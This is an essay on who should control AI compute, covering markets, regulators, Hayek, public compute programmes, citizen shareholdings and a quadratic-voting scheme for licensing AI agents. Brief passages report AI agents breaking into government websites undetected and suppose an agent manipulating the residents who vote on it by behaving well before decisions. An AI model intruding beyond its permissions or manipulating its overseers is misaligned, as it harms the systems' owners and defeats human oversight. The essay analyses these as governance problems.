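The decision to train a better chatbot seriously affects a start-up that loses its customers to it and an illustrator who stops getting commissions. If all such people could demand a justification, a company could hardly do anything, and Goodin's version of the all-affected principle would extend that right to the rest of the world. Defenders of property rights add that the shareholders paid for the chips, and that being affected by how other people use their property does not normally give anyone a claim over it.

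The law, though, already makes a factory owner liable to the neighbours for poisoning their water but not to a competitor for charging lower prices. The competitor loses because customers chose someone else, whereas the neighbours had no choice. The second premise can likewise be limited to serious and foreseeable harm that people cannot avoid by refusing to deal with the company. Someone who catches an engineered disease would be covered, but the start-up would not. A worker replaced by a model is a borderline case, because the employer chose to buy the model.

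People can also hold a company to account without voting on each decision. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public needs ways to collectively contest decisions that do not follow its interests, as a guard against error, exclusion and arbitrary power. For compute, a safety group or a trade union might file a complaint that a regulator has to investigate, and nobody would need a complete list of those affected. But a national regulator would answer to its own country's voters. Most of the people a dangerous model could harm live in other countries, and they would have to rely on people in the regulator's country to complain for them.

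### What markets, courts and employees already do

Defenders of the market can point out that companies face pressure from more than their shareholders. Unhappy customers leave, injured people sue, and employees resign or talk to reporters. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Japan Today, *Trump says he will not tolerate attempts to slow AI growth*). Within about a week, without an order from any agency, Amodei had proposed a slowdown and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed it. Amodei attributes his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, so the warnings may not have caused it, but they did make the subject hard for other executives to avoid.

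Altman defends a looser approach than Anthropic's. He said in an October interview that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. That is a good reason to let adults use a model to study a diagnosis or start a business without asking an official whether the use is worthwhile, but it is a weak justification for harm to people who never used the model, such as patients whose hospital a criminal shut down with its help.

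Markets, courts and employees can also act only on what they know. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen 2026) describes several cases in which OpenAI withheld information or missed problems it should have noticed. When employees gave security warnings, OpenAI disregarded them and said that testing had to keep up with the release schedule. In August it learned that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but it did not notify the government until 10 September, and then through a public mailbox. It did not notice that its agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found those intrusions.

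An outsider who cannot promptly learn of a break-in is unlikely to find out that 3,400 chips have moved from one research team to another. Lawsuits are also limited because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If an accident did more damage than the company was worth, someone else would bear the rest, so the threat of damages deters ordinary accidents better than catastrophic ones.

### Karpf's case against Amodei

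A company could answer these arguments by letting outsiders examine its work. Under Amodei's plan, developers would first give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, objects to letting Amodei set the terms. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere and that a commercial race produces the worst outcomes. But he argues that Anthropic is winning that race and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the company's stock market listing. Karpf thinks every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any part that hindered it.

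Karpf's best argument concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but governments force banks to admit supervisors by threatening heavy fines. An AI developer that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. Karpf also raises the problem of pay, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the staff beside them, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn similar salaries, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after Arthur Andersen had approved its accounts.

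Amodei has a fair reply to part of this. Karpf describes him as wanting the industry to regulate itself, but Amodei's essay calls on governments to make other developers admit evaluators too, concedes that some coordination between companies will need government support, and says that "society must have a say" in how people use AI. A rule that suits Anthropic may also be a good one. Anthropic also delayed a training run in November while preparing for a listing, which counts somewhat against Karpf's prediction.

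The criticism of the evaluators holds even if Amodei is trustworthy, because his successor might not be. A law giving evaluators a right of access would solve that problem, but not the problem of pay, which affects government inspectors at least as much.

### Powers that governments have but seldom use

A sceptic can accept all of this and still question the need for a new authority. On 14 September President Trump wrote that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (KSL, *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*). Karpf, who wants far more regulation than Trump does, agrees, and cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, who says the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. If officials don't use the powers they have, they may not use new ones either.

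Those powers mostly don't cover how companies allocate compute. Prosecutors can charge people for computer crimes, and the FTC can act against deceptive claims, but neither can demand that a company explain why safety research gets 6% of its research compute. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026), a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, argues more generally that states still control markets and strategic inputs such as chips, but private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. He writes that the most important chokepoints, including compute, are "controlled by a handful of men".

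He cites the Global Digital Compact of 2024 as an example. In it, the member states of the United Nations committed to making their own digital legislation comply with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. He cites American export controls as evidence that some states can still restrict compute. He thinks the diffusion rule, which one administration adopted and the next refused to enforce, shows how much that power depends on who holds office.

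Chesterman's essay supports the fourth premise well on where decisions are made, but it also gives reason for caution about the fifth. He complains that Maas writes "we" more than 400 times without explaining who has both the power to govern AI and a reason to do it. The term "the public" has the same problem. A particular president would appoint the head of a compute authority and a particular legislature would set its budget, and either might prefer that the authority do nothing.

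Officials can also influence companies without using a legal power. In November, Trump told CBS that after someone reported the leader of a major AI company for "doing something bad with AI", "we" telephoned the leader, and that a warning about jail changed the leader's behaviour. He named neither the leader nor the company, and EconoTimes' *Trump Says Jail Warning Changed Unnamed AI Company Leader's Behavior* (2026) describes the account as unverified. If it is true, a government changed a private decision about AI with one phone call. But nobody published a charge or a reason, and no judge reviewed the threat, so the public cannot tell whether officials prevented a disaster or bullied someone who had done nothing wrong.

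### What officials would need to know

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case against central allocation in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns local and temporary circumstances that no one could report to a planner. Prices let people act on it anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

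A hospital, a games studio and a shipping company that rent chips each have some idea of what an hour on 1,000 chips is worth to them this week, and an official does not. If officials fixed every user's share in advance, they would give chips to people with little use for them and learn of the mistake months later.

Inside an AI developer, managers rather than market prices divide the chips between safety and capabilities research, as OpenAI's president described in 2025. So a regulator who questions those managers is not overriding a price. Hayek himself accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that prices fail where damage such as factory smoke falls on people outside the transaction.

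A regulator would still know less than a company's head of research about which experiments are promising. If it demanded that 20% of compute go to safety, the company could relabel other work or run worthless safety experiments. Hayek's argument is close to decisive against officials assigning chips to individual customers, but it is much weaker against a limit on one dangerous use that leaves the company free to decide everything else.

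### Capture and the power of the state

Regulators often come to serve the industry they regulate, because companies have money and expertise and care intensely about each rule, while most of the public has little time to follow it. Karpf's argument about pay applies here. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, and any of them could probably earn several times as much at a developer. This part of the problem is cheap to fix, since paying 36 people $400,000 each would cost $14.4 million a year. Anthropic takes in that much revenue within two hours at its third-quarter rate. A law could require developers to pay for their own supervision, as the United States already does with national banks.

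Political influence is a harder problem to solve with money. Mackenzie Austin (2026) points out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, whose agency is investigating several AI companies, also sits on the administration's new task force for managing relations with them. Austin also describes an industry alternative, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate testing and incident reports. It is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works because the SEC oversees it, and no agency would oversee the new body. The comparison suggests a compromise in which industry experts write the detailed rules and a public agency could reject them and punish violations. That would reduce the knowledge problem without relying on companies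 to enforce rules against themselves.

A government with control over compute could also turn it against its own citizens. Chesterman recalls that the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop limits on military use concerning lethal decisions and mass domestic surveillance. If the government had already been allocating Anthropic's chips, officials could have pressed that demand by cutting the company's supply. In *The Infrastructural Transformation of the Public*, Diez and Beer (2026) argue that technology can strengthen a state while creating new concentrations of power.

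This danger is a strong reason not to put all compute under one office. It is a weaker objection to an agency that can inspect companies and limit some uses but cannot take chips or run anything on them. Private control is also risky because the head of a developer could let a would-be autocrat use the same chips. Independent courts and a fixed legal mandate would help keep the agency within its limits, but a president who could dismiss its leaders, as Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, might still use it against opponents.

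### Three requirements for legitimate governance

Austin argues that any system of AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. She says the present arrangements do not meet these requirements because a few executives and officials make the decisions in private meetings, and commercial and political incentives push them to move quickly.

These requirements largely overlap with the five questions about accountability, and they apply to both companies and governments. A ministry that allocated chips in secret would meet none of the three, even if voters had elected the minister.

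The public can be represented in decisions about AI without waiting for an election. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* describes citizens' assemblies and panels on AI, including ones in Snohomish and Utah, that bring the public's views into policy. An assembly could consider how much risk from capabilities research people are willing to accept, a question of values that engineers have no special authority to settle. It could not force a company to follow its advice, so it would have to work with a regulator or legislature that can.

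### A president against caution

Trump's response to the proposed slowdown is awkward for anyone who wants public authority over compute. Amodei published his essay on 12 September. The next day Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics and said he did not want to lose the American lead over China, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On 14 September he posted his claim about criminal and regulatory power, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 19 September he wrote that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth.

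Austin reads the post about criminal power as a threat to use that power against companies that tried to slow down. The post's wording, as Reuters quoted it, doesn't set that condition, and could also mean that existing law is enough to punish companies that do harm. But companies have to guess what a president will do, and a lawyer who read both September posts would have had good reason to advise against joining a slowdown.

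*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump regards AI as a contest with China that the United States must win, and that he and his allies consider the safety warnings overblown or self-serving. His concern about China is serious, because if China would keep going regardless, a slowdown could leave a government that voters cannot remove in control of the most powerful systems.

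Most Americans nevertheless seem to want more caution than Trump does. The best evidence comes from two national polls taken in late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an AP-NORC survey summarised in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports an earlier Fox News poll, and *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (Political Wire, 2026) reports a CNBC poll that also covers Trump's own base.

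| Poll | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 US adults, 24–27 September 2026, margin of error 3.5 points | Whether to require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same adults | Which of four options comes closest to what US AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, 47% slow down |
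| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026, margin of error 2.9 points | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Fox News, in Balara | Registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| CNBC, in Political Wire | Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, October 2026 | Whether companies should keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, or pause | Nearly 55% keep developing, 27% pause |

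The wording matters a good deal. Only the Fox News question here asked people to choose between caution and competing with China, and four in five chose caution. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, but *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) notes that it is unclear how they would rank that against safety. When AP-NORC asked about the importance of several government priorities, about eight in ten adults called human control of AI extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Support for slowing down also varies between polls. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reported in mid-September that half of voters in one poll thought AI was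 moving too fast.

None of these questions was about compute, or about whether the government should be able to stop a company from slowing down. It is also easy to favour safety standards in a poll that doesn't mention their drawbacks. The public is much surer that it wants caution than about whom it trusts to provide it. In the AP-NORC survey, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39% said they trusted neither party to handle it well. Fox News found little agreement on who should regulate AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, Americans preferred that scientific organisations and government regulators make decisions about the development of advanced AI, and ranked the companies fourth.

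Elected officials do not have to follow opinion polls. Trump might know more about China's progress than the public does, and Grant and Keohane's trustee model allows an official to defend an unpopular decision. The greater problem is that he used his position without citing a particular law, saying what a company would have to do to break the law, or giving the companies a decision they could appeal. Voters could react in November's elections, and Republicans lost both chambers of Congress, but people voted for many reasons. Trump was not on the ballot and cannot run for a third term.

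A public authority could have the same fault if it could order developers to speed up as well as slow down, because its orders could change with the president. Congress could avoid this by letting the agency require more caution than a company wants but never less. Anthropic could then still delay a training run, as it did in November, even if the president objected. A company might claim to be cautious when it wanted to restrict supply and raise prices, but competition authorities could investigate that.

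### A company automates its own research

At Anthropic, AI systems doing AI research largely on their own used about 12% of research compute during one week in July. Suppose a developer gave such systems 60,000 of its 100,000 chips. If Amodei is right about the source of this year's acceleration, people everywhere would have a serious stake in that decision. Customers could not see it, and investors might welcome it. California would receive a summary of the risks of internal use but could not limit how many chips the developer used this way, and the EU's rules mainly cover models on the market.

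All five premises look fairly strong in this case. A regulator would need to know roughly how many chips were doing automated research, not the best use of every chip, and would need the power to halt the research if the company could not show that it was under control. The regulator would have to be able to use that power in advance, because a hearing after a catastrophe would be of little use. The main doubt is whether a regulator could tell automated research from ordinary programming, since both involve models writing code.

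### A company drops its free users

Suppose the same developer takes 10,000 chips away from people who use its chatbot without paying and gives them to business customers. Students and small charities may be annoyed, and some may lose a tool they relied on. But they can see what has happened, and most of them can switch to a competitor or to a model whose weights are public. If enough of them object, another company can win them over.

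Here the argument's first premise is false for most users, and its third is false for nearly all. Officials would also face Hayek's problem in full, because they would have to weigh a student's essay against a shipping company's timetable. A government that wants poorer people to have access can pay for it without controlling a company's chips. The answer would change if one company became the only provider of something people could not reasonably do without. Governments regulate water and electricity companies for that reason.

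### A government takes chips for a war

In the third case, a public authority makes a very serious decision. The Army uses the Defense Production Act to claim 20,000 chips for a war. Businesses lose capacity they have paid for, and civilians in another country are also affected, because the Army may use the chips to choose targets.

Public authority requires more than a government making the decision. This case needs further scrutiny because the Army has an interest in the outcome and can keep its reasons secret, and the people most at risk cannot vote in the United States. They need a different public body that can question the Army, such as a court or a congressional committee with access to classified files. The government can reasonably answer that a hearing would take too long in wartime. Congress could let the Army take the chips at once, provided that the order expired after, say,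 60 days unless a committee approved an extension.

That check would protect foreign civilians only as far as American legislators cared about them. It would also be harder to maintain if officials already allocated compute in peacetime. They would have a complete list of the chips and their users, and a president could redirect the chips without invoking an emergency law.

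## Publicly owned compute and shares for citizens

A government can give the public a say over compute by paying for compute itself and deciding who may use it, without regulating companies' chips. Several governments do this, but with much less compute than the leading developers have. Some writers want to go further and give each citizen a direct claim on compute or on the companies that own it.

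### The main programmes in 2026

| Programme | Size | Public money | Who can apply | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | No fixed stock of chips; about 900 research teams and educators served by mid-2026 | $35 million over five years for an operations centre | US researchers, educators, students, start-ups and small businesses | National Science Foundation (NSF), with 13 partner agencies |
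| EU AI factories | 19 sites, with up to 25,000 AI chips each | About €10 billion for 2021–2027, including other supercomputers | Companies, researchers and public bodies in the EU and associated countries | EuroHPC Joint Undertaking |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to seven planned, with at least 600,000 chips between them | €1 billion of firm EU money, which member states must at least match | Start-ups, industry, universities and public authorities | Private consortia that EuroHPC selects |
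| UK AI Research Resource | About 6,500 chips in Bristol and Cambridge in 2025 | About £300 million at first, with over £1 billion promised for expansion by 2030 | UK researchers, public bodies and small companies | Science ministry and UK Research and Innovation |
| IndiaAI compute programme | More than 38,000 chips by early 2026 | Nearly half of a five-year budget of about $1.2 billion | Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | A unit of the electronics and IT ministry |
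| California's CalCompute | None yet | Depends on the legislature | Not yet decided | A planning group in the state's Government Operations Agency |

Only some of these programmes own their chips. NAIRR, which began as a pilot in January 2024, passes on resources from federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a university guide from UCR Research Computing, recommends it for training jobs that need hundreds of H100s or older chips, and mentions free credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The $35 million pays the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a portal, train users and coordinate suppliers (Bruch, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, 2026). A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full national resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

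The Indian government pays up to 40% of the cost of using chips owned by private cloud companies. It has allotted 4,096 H100s to one start-up, Sarvam, to build an Indian language model. California's CalCompute is still only a proposal. The state's SB 53 calls for a group of academics, trade unionists and other experts to produce a plan for it by January 2027.

The EU's gigafactories will be mostly private too. EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers on behalf of the EU and participating countries, opened bidding on 30 July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. It wants four sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The plan is for up to €10 billion of public money to attract at least €20 billion of private investment (Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call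 for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*).

The public money will buy computing time once the sites are running. The EU will pay for time worth at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must pay at least as much as the EU. Another think-tank article, Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), points out that the EU has not yet adopted the budget on which its further €4 billion depends. The firm €1 billion and the states' matching €1 billion together cover about 7% of the €30 billion total. Private operators will decide who gets most of the rest of the capacity.

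### One application to an AI factory

Suppose a start-up in Lyon needs 200,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) to train a model that turns doctors' dictation into medical records. The smallest awards go to whoever applies first, after a check of at most two working days. A company that needs up to 50,000 GPU-hours over no more than three months can get approval within four working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. The Lyon company needs more, so it must use the Large Scale route, which is open to projects lasting up to a year, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*.

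The call is always open, with two cut-off dates a month. The company fills in an online form, and EuroHPC checks that it is based in an eligible country. The AI Factory Industrial Innovation Group then selects which applicants receive time. Industrial AI projects can receive up to 30% of the EU's share of time on the machines, according to slides from the ADR Association (2025). If selected, the company pays nothing. At a commercial price of, say, $2.50 an hour, the award would be worth $500,000.

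Afterwards the company must submit a report, credit EuroHPC in related publications and help publicise the results. The general conditions on EuroHPC's website do not mention an outside audit of what the user did. The European Court of Auditors examines EuroHPC's own accounts every year, and the European Parliament decides whether to approve how EuroHPC spent its budget.

This does reasonably well on most of the five accountability questions. EuroHPC must explain its awards, and auditors and the European Parliament can demand its records. The sanctions are weaker, since Parliament can criticise EuroHPC or press for a smaller budget but is unlikely to reverse a particular award. European voters are represented indirectly. But a patient whose records the model gets wrong has no role in the awards, and would have to complain to the hospital or a regulator.

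The amounts of compute are small by industry standards. JUPITER, the German supercomputer at the centre of one AI factory, has about 24,000 chips that are roughly as fast as H100s. Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s in December 2025, or about 50 times as many. It could have supplied the Lyon company's 200,000 GPU-hours in ten minutes.

### Ostrom's principles and who sets the rules

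The Lyon company had no role in writing the rules it applied under. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, which classifies ways to govern AI collectively, considers the lack of such a role the main gap in public compute programmes.

The paper builds on an old argument about shared resources. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains from adding an animal while all bear the damage. Many people concluded that only private ownership or state control could prevent this. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed together, some for centuries. Hardin's pasture was open to anyone, but these communities limited who could use the resource and made their own rules. In 1990 Ostrom identified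 eight features the lasting arrangements tended to share.

| Ostrom's principle | What it could mean for 10,000 shared chips |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which chips are shared and who may use them |
| Rules that fit local conditions | What users take is in proportion to the money, data or work they contribute |
| Collective choice | Users can help change the rules for awarding time |
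| Monitoring | Users, or people who answer to them, check who used how much |
| Graduated sanctions | A first misuse brings a warning and repeated misuse a ban |
| Conflict resolution | A rejected applicant can get a quick, cheap hearing |
| Right to organise | The government lets users run the cluster themselves |
| Nested layers | Local clusters manage their own affairs within a national system |

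Garrido-Merchán applies the eight principles to five resources that AI depends on: data, compute, models, shared knowledge such as benchmarks, and energy. Public compute rates well on legal recognition, and on monitoring because chip use is easy to measure. EuroHPC is also a good example of nested layers, with national centres inside a European body. EuroHPC and NAIRR are both weak on collective choice. NAIRR has an advisory structure, but administrators decide who is eligible and how much compute each project gets. These ratings, which Garrido-Merchán calls "a map, not a measurement", are one author's reading of published evidence.

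NAIRR's new operations centre will set up a user forum, but Bruch reports nothing to suggest that the forum will be able to change how NAIRR awards computing time. Giving it that power would make administrators answer to the people whose applications they reject, but it would do less for everyone else. The farmers Ostrom studied used the water and also suffered when it ran out, whereas scientists who use a public cluster bear only a small part of the consequences of the models they train. A committee of users might also favour established laboratories over newcomers. Administrators at least answer to elected politicians, so a mixed board with seats for users, patients and workers would probably be better than control by users alone.

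Garrido-Merchán also warns that sharing only one of the five resources is fragile. The Lyon company could train its model on public chips and then charge hospitals whatever it liked. By contrast, an open scientific collaboration trained the language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and released it for others to use. The EU could require every company that gets free compute to publish its model, but start-ups that need something to sell might then stop applying.

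### Ellen Goodman's case for spreading control

In the summer of 2026 Mark Zuckerberg published a manifesto that promised superintelligence for everyone, partly through models whose weights anyone can download. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, replied in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026) that this cannot work while a few companies control the chips. She argues that a free model is of little use to someone who cannot afford to run it, and that whoever rents out the chips can set the terms. Zuckerberg accepts that compute will always be limited. He proposes that companies build more of it and commit most of it to people's own goals, which leaves the companies to decide who gets what.

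*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this argument. It recommends a strategy for public-interest access to compute, for running models as well as developing them. In the foreword, the university's rector notes that an AI system can have an open licence and still be out of reach for most people, because the computing power and expertise are elsewhere.

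Goodman proposes three kinds of remedy. The first is to make cloud companies serve customers without discrimination, as telephone companies have long had to. The second is public compute, including "civic compute credits" that large data centre owners would have to set aside for charities, local governments and schools. American cable companies similarly had to reserve channels for public use when they built their networks. The third is to make companies disclose how much compute they control, who gets it (including their own teams) and at what price.

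The credits could be large compared with existing public programmes. If the owner of the original 100,000 chips in Memphis set aside 1%, those 1,000 chips would provide 8.76 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 175 awards at the upper limit of the EU's Fast Lane. The cost would fall on the company and probably its customers, as a tax would. A city that demanded credits in return for a building permit would be subject to the Supreme Court's limits on permit conditions, so a general law would be safer.

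A duty to serve all customers equally is harder to apply when chips are scarce. A telephone company can usually carry one more call, but a cloud company that accepts one large customer may have to turn away another. It would need a fair way to ration chips, and a rule that favoured the highest bidder would help the largest developers most. The duty would still stop a cloud company from cutting off a developer for competing with the company's own models.

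### Cost, obsolescence, low use and dependence on suppliers

Governments cannot match what the industry spends. Alphabet alone expects capital spending of $180–190 billion in 2026 (european.cloud, 2026), about five times the hoped-for total for all seven gigafactories. This is a good reason not to try to overtake the leading developers with public money, but it matters less for research that needs only hundreds of chips and that companies have little reason to fund. For example, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR to study whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code.

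Chips also age quickly. EuroHPC assumes a working life of about five years, and a public body that takes two years to choose a supplier may start with old equipment. But old chips can stay valuable when compute is scarce. The first H100s in Colossus 1 were about two years old when Anthropic rented it. The EU is buying computing time rather than machines, which leaves more of the risk with the gigafactories' operators but gives up ownership. Its promise to buy also protects the operators if other customers do not come.

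A machine can also sit idle because its intended users find it too difficult to use. *AI Factories* (2025) explains that supercomputers usually give users direct access to the hardware and expect them to know how to program many processors at once, while commercial clouds offer ready-made services. The paper argues that training ordinary AI practitioners in supercomputing is unrealistic, and recommends combining the two approaches. The EU's small starter awards and NAIRR's new portal are meant to help users with this difficulty. The gigafactories face the larger risk that European companies will not want enough compute to fill them.

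For that reason the tender allows the big American cloud companies to become major customers. Their part of a site may be exempt from the rules meant to keep it under European control. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that the chips will also be American. Poland's basic allowance under the abandoned American diffusion rule would have been too small for even one gigafactory, and a future US government could adopt a similar rule.

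Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, replies to critics of private partnerships that the public sector cannot build its own version of everything the AI industry has made. That is almost certainly right, but the public sector can decide how compute is used without building it, just as a city can set bus routes without manufacturing buses. The terms of the contract matter more than who made the chips. Cominassi and Bani argue in *Who Decides What Public Money Builds* that without public control and a publicly chosen purpose, investment "buys capacity that others will steer". A university that buys its own chips can keep using them even if it displeases the manufacturer, whereas a researcher who studies Anthropic's models with credits from Anthropic could lose those credits if the company stopped supplying them.

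### An allowance of compute for everyone

Public clusters serve people who have a project and the skill to apply for access. In 2024 Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute", which would also reach everyone else. Each person would get a share of the compute that runs a future OpenAI model, and could use it, sell it or donate it, for instance to cancer research.

The case for an allowance depends on how useful AI becomes. The British journalist James O'Malley pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and regularly runs out of usage; $100 a month would buy five times as much. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) calls this only annoying for now. But if AI agents come to manage people's money and argue with the benefits office for them, people who can afford more compute will get better results, and the poor will fall further behind.

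An allowance would be expensive but possible. Giving each of 340 million Americans one minute a day on an H100 would take about 236,000 chips running around the clock. The chips would cost $8 billion at the H100's release price and draw about 300 megawatts, not counting cooling, networking and storage. Many people would leave their minutes unused, so a real scheme could run on fewer chips.

If people could sell their share of compute, many of the poorest would probably sell it to companies, and the government might as well have given them cash. Supporters could answer that if the price of compute rose, a fixed amount of cash would buy less computation, while a fixed amount of compute could still do the same work. If people could not sell their share, much of the compute might go to waste.

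An allowance also spreads the use of compute more than control over it. In his manifesto, Zuckerberg offers free access for billions of people and an auction for anyone who wants more. Daly, a critic of the manifesto, says everyone would still depend on one company's machines, updates and rules. The same applies to Altman's slices if OpenAI runs the model. A person could choose what to ask the model but could not question the company about the rest of its chips. A voucher that people could spend with any provider, including a public one, would reduce this dependence.

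### Public shareholdings

Citizens could instead own part of the companies. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed that large American companies pay an annual tax in shares worth 2.5% of their market value. A public fund would hold the shares and pay every adult. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in September 2026, one year's contribution from the company would be worth $35 billion, or about $130 per American adult.

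Shares also carry votes, but a public fund could not outvote Zuckerberg at Meta or the co-founders at Anthropic. When the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in August 2025, it did not ask for a board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A stake like that brings in money if the company does well but gives the public little say over what it does.

A public fund might have more influence in court. If it owned 2.5% of OpenAI, it would pass the 2% threshold for suing the directors over how they balance profit against the company's public purpose. It would probably lose, though, if the directors had made an informed decision.

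Owning shares would also give the public a financial interest in OpenAI's growth. If a safety rule cut the company's value by a tenth, a fund with $35 billion of its shares would lose $3.5 billion, and people might see their payments fall. A government that profits from AI companies would have a reason to regulate them gently. The fund could reduce this conflict by keeping its managers separate from the regulator and investing in the whole stock market, though investing that broadly would mean holding less of any one developer.

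### Letting affected people authorise an agent

A public fund's voting power depends on how many shares it holds. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a rule that gives more weight to the number of people on each side. The rule governs a single AI agent already in use. People who benefit from the agent pay to keep it running, people it harms pay to stop it, and the result determines how much compute the agent receives for the next period.

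Support and opposition are each calculated by adding the square roots of the individual payments and squaring the total:

support = (√x₁ + √x₂ + …)²

opposition = (√z₁ + √z₂ + …)²

Here each x is one supporter's payment and each z is one objector's. The agent may start only if three conditions hold:

- an outside safety assessment has approved it;
- support reaches a minimum level;
- support exceeds opposition by a set margin.

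In the paper's example, five supporters pay 4 each, for a total of 20, and one objector pays 36. Support is (5 × 2)² = 100 and opposition is 36, so the supporters win by 64 even though the objector spent more than all of them together.

A town can require a smaller lead to keep an agent running than to start it, so that the agent does not keep switching on and off. Suppose the town requires a lead of 50 to start and 20 to continue. If one of the five supporters drops out, support falls to 64 and the lead to 28, so the agent continues. If a second drops out, support equals opposition and the agent stops.

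A larger lead releases more compute, up to a ceiling that safety assessors set in advance and that no payment can raise. The decision takes the form of a digital licence that the chips themselves verify. The chips stop when the agent has used up its allowance or the licence expires. So far, such hardware exists only as prototypes. Whoever holds the key that signs the licences has final control over the compute, so a town would have to decide whether to give the key to a regulator, an independent agent or several representatives jointly.

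The company that runs the agent also deposits a bond, which goes to injured objectors if an investigation confirms that the agent did harm. In return, the company can lose no more than the bond as long as it stays within its licence. Chandra and colleagues include this limit because few companies would otherwise accept a system that lets outsiders switch off their product. They expect adoption where a regulator requires it, or where the agent's customers and the affected community are the same people, as in a cooperative.

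The model fits an agent that divides electricity among a town's users, or one that schedules experiments on shared scientific equipment. In both cases it is fairly clear who is affected, mistakes are mostly reversible, and people can check afterwards whether the agent did its job. The paper excludes general chatbots, because their users do not form a definite community. It also excludes weapons and anything that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, so most decisions about training frontier models are outside its scope.

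Even for a town's electricity, the rule depends on knowing who is a real person. If the objector in the example could pose as three people paying 12 each, the opposition would rise from 36 to 108 and defeat the five supporters. The model assumes that someone else has already solved this problem, as well as the boundary problem of deciding who counts as affected. Money still matters, since a single objector who paid more than 100 would outweigh all five supporters. A town could limit that advantage by giving every resident the same number of voting credits to use instead of money.

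The agent may influence the people who vote on it, which Chandra and colleagues consider the deepest problem and leave unsolved. It could behave well just before each decision, or persuade residents that they need it more than they do. Earlier research on paying for public projects offers no solution, because it dealt with projects such as bridges, which can't influence voters. Basing compensation on confirmed harm rather than on the agent's popularity helps a little, but someone still has to decide what counts as harm, and chips can record only what they ran.

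## Verified disclosure and caps on companies' compute use

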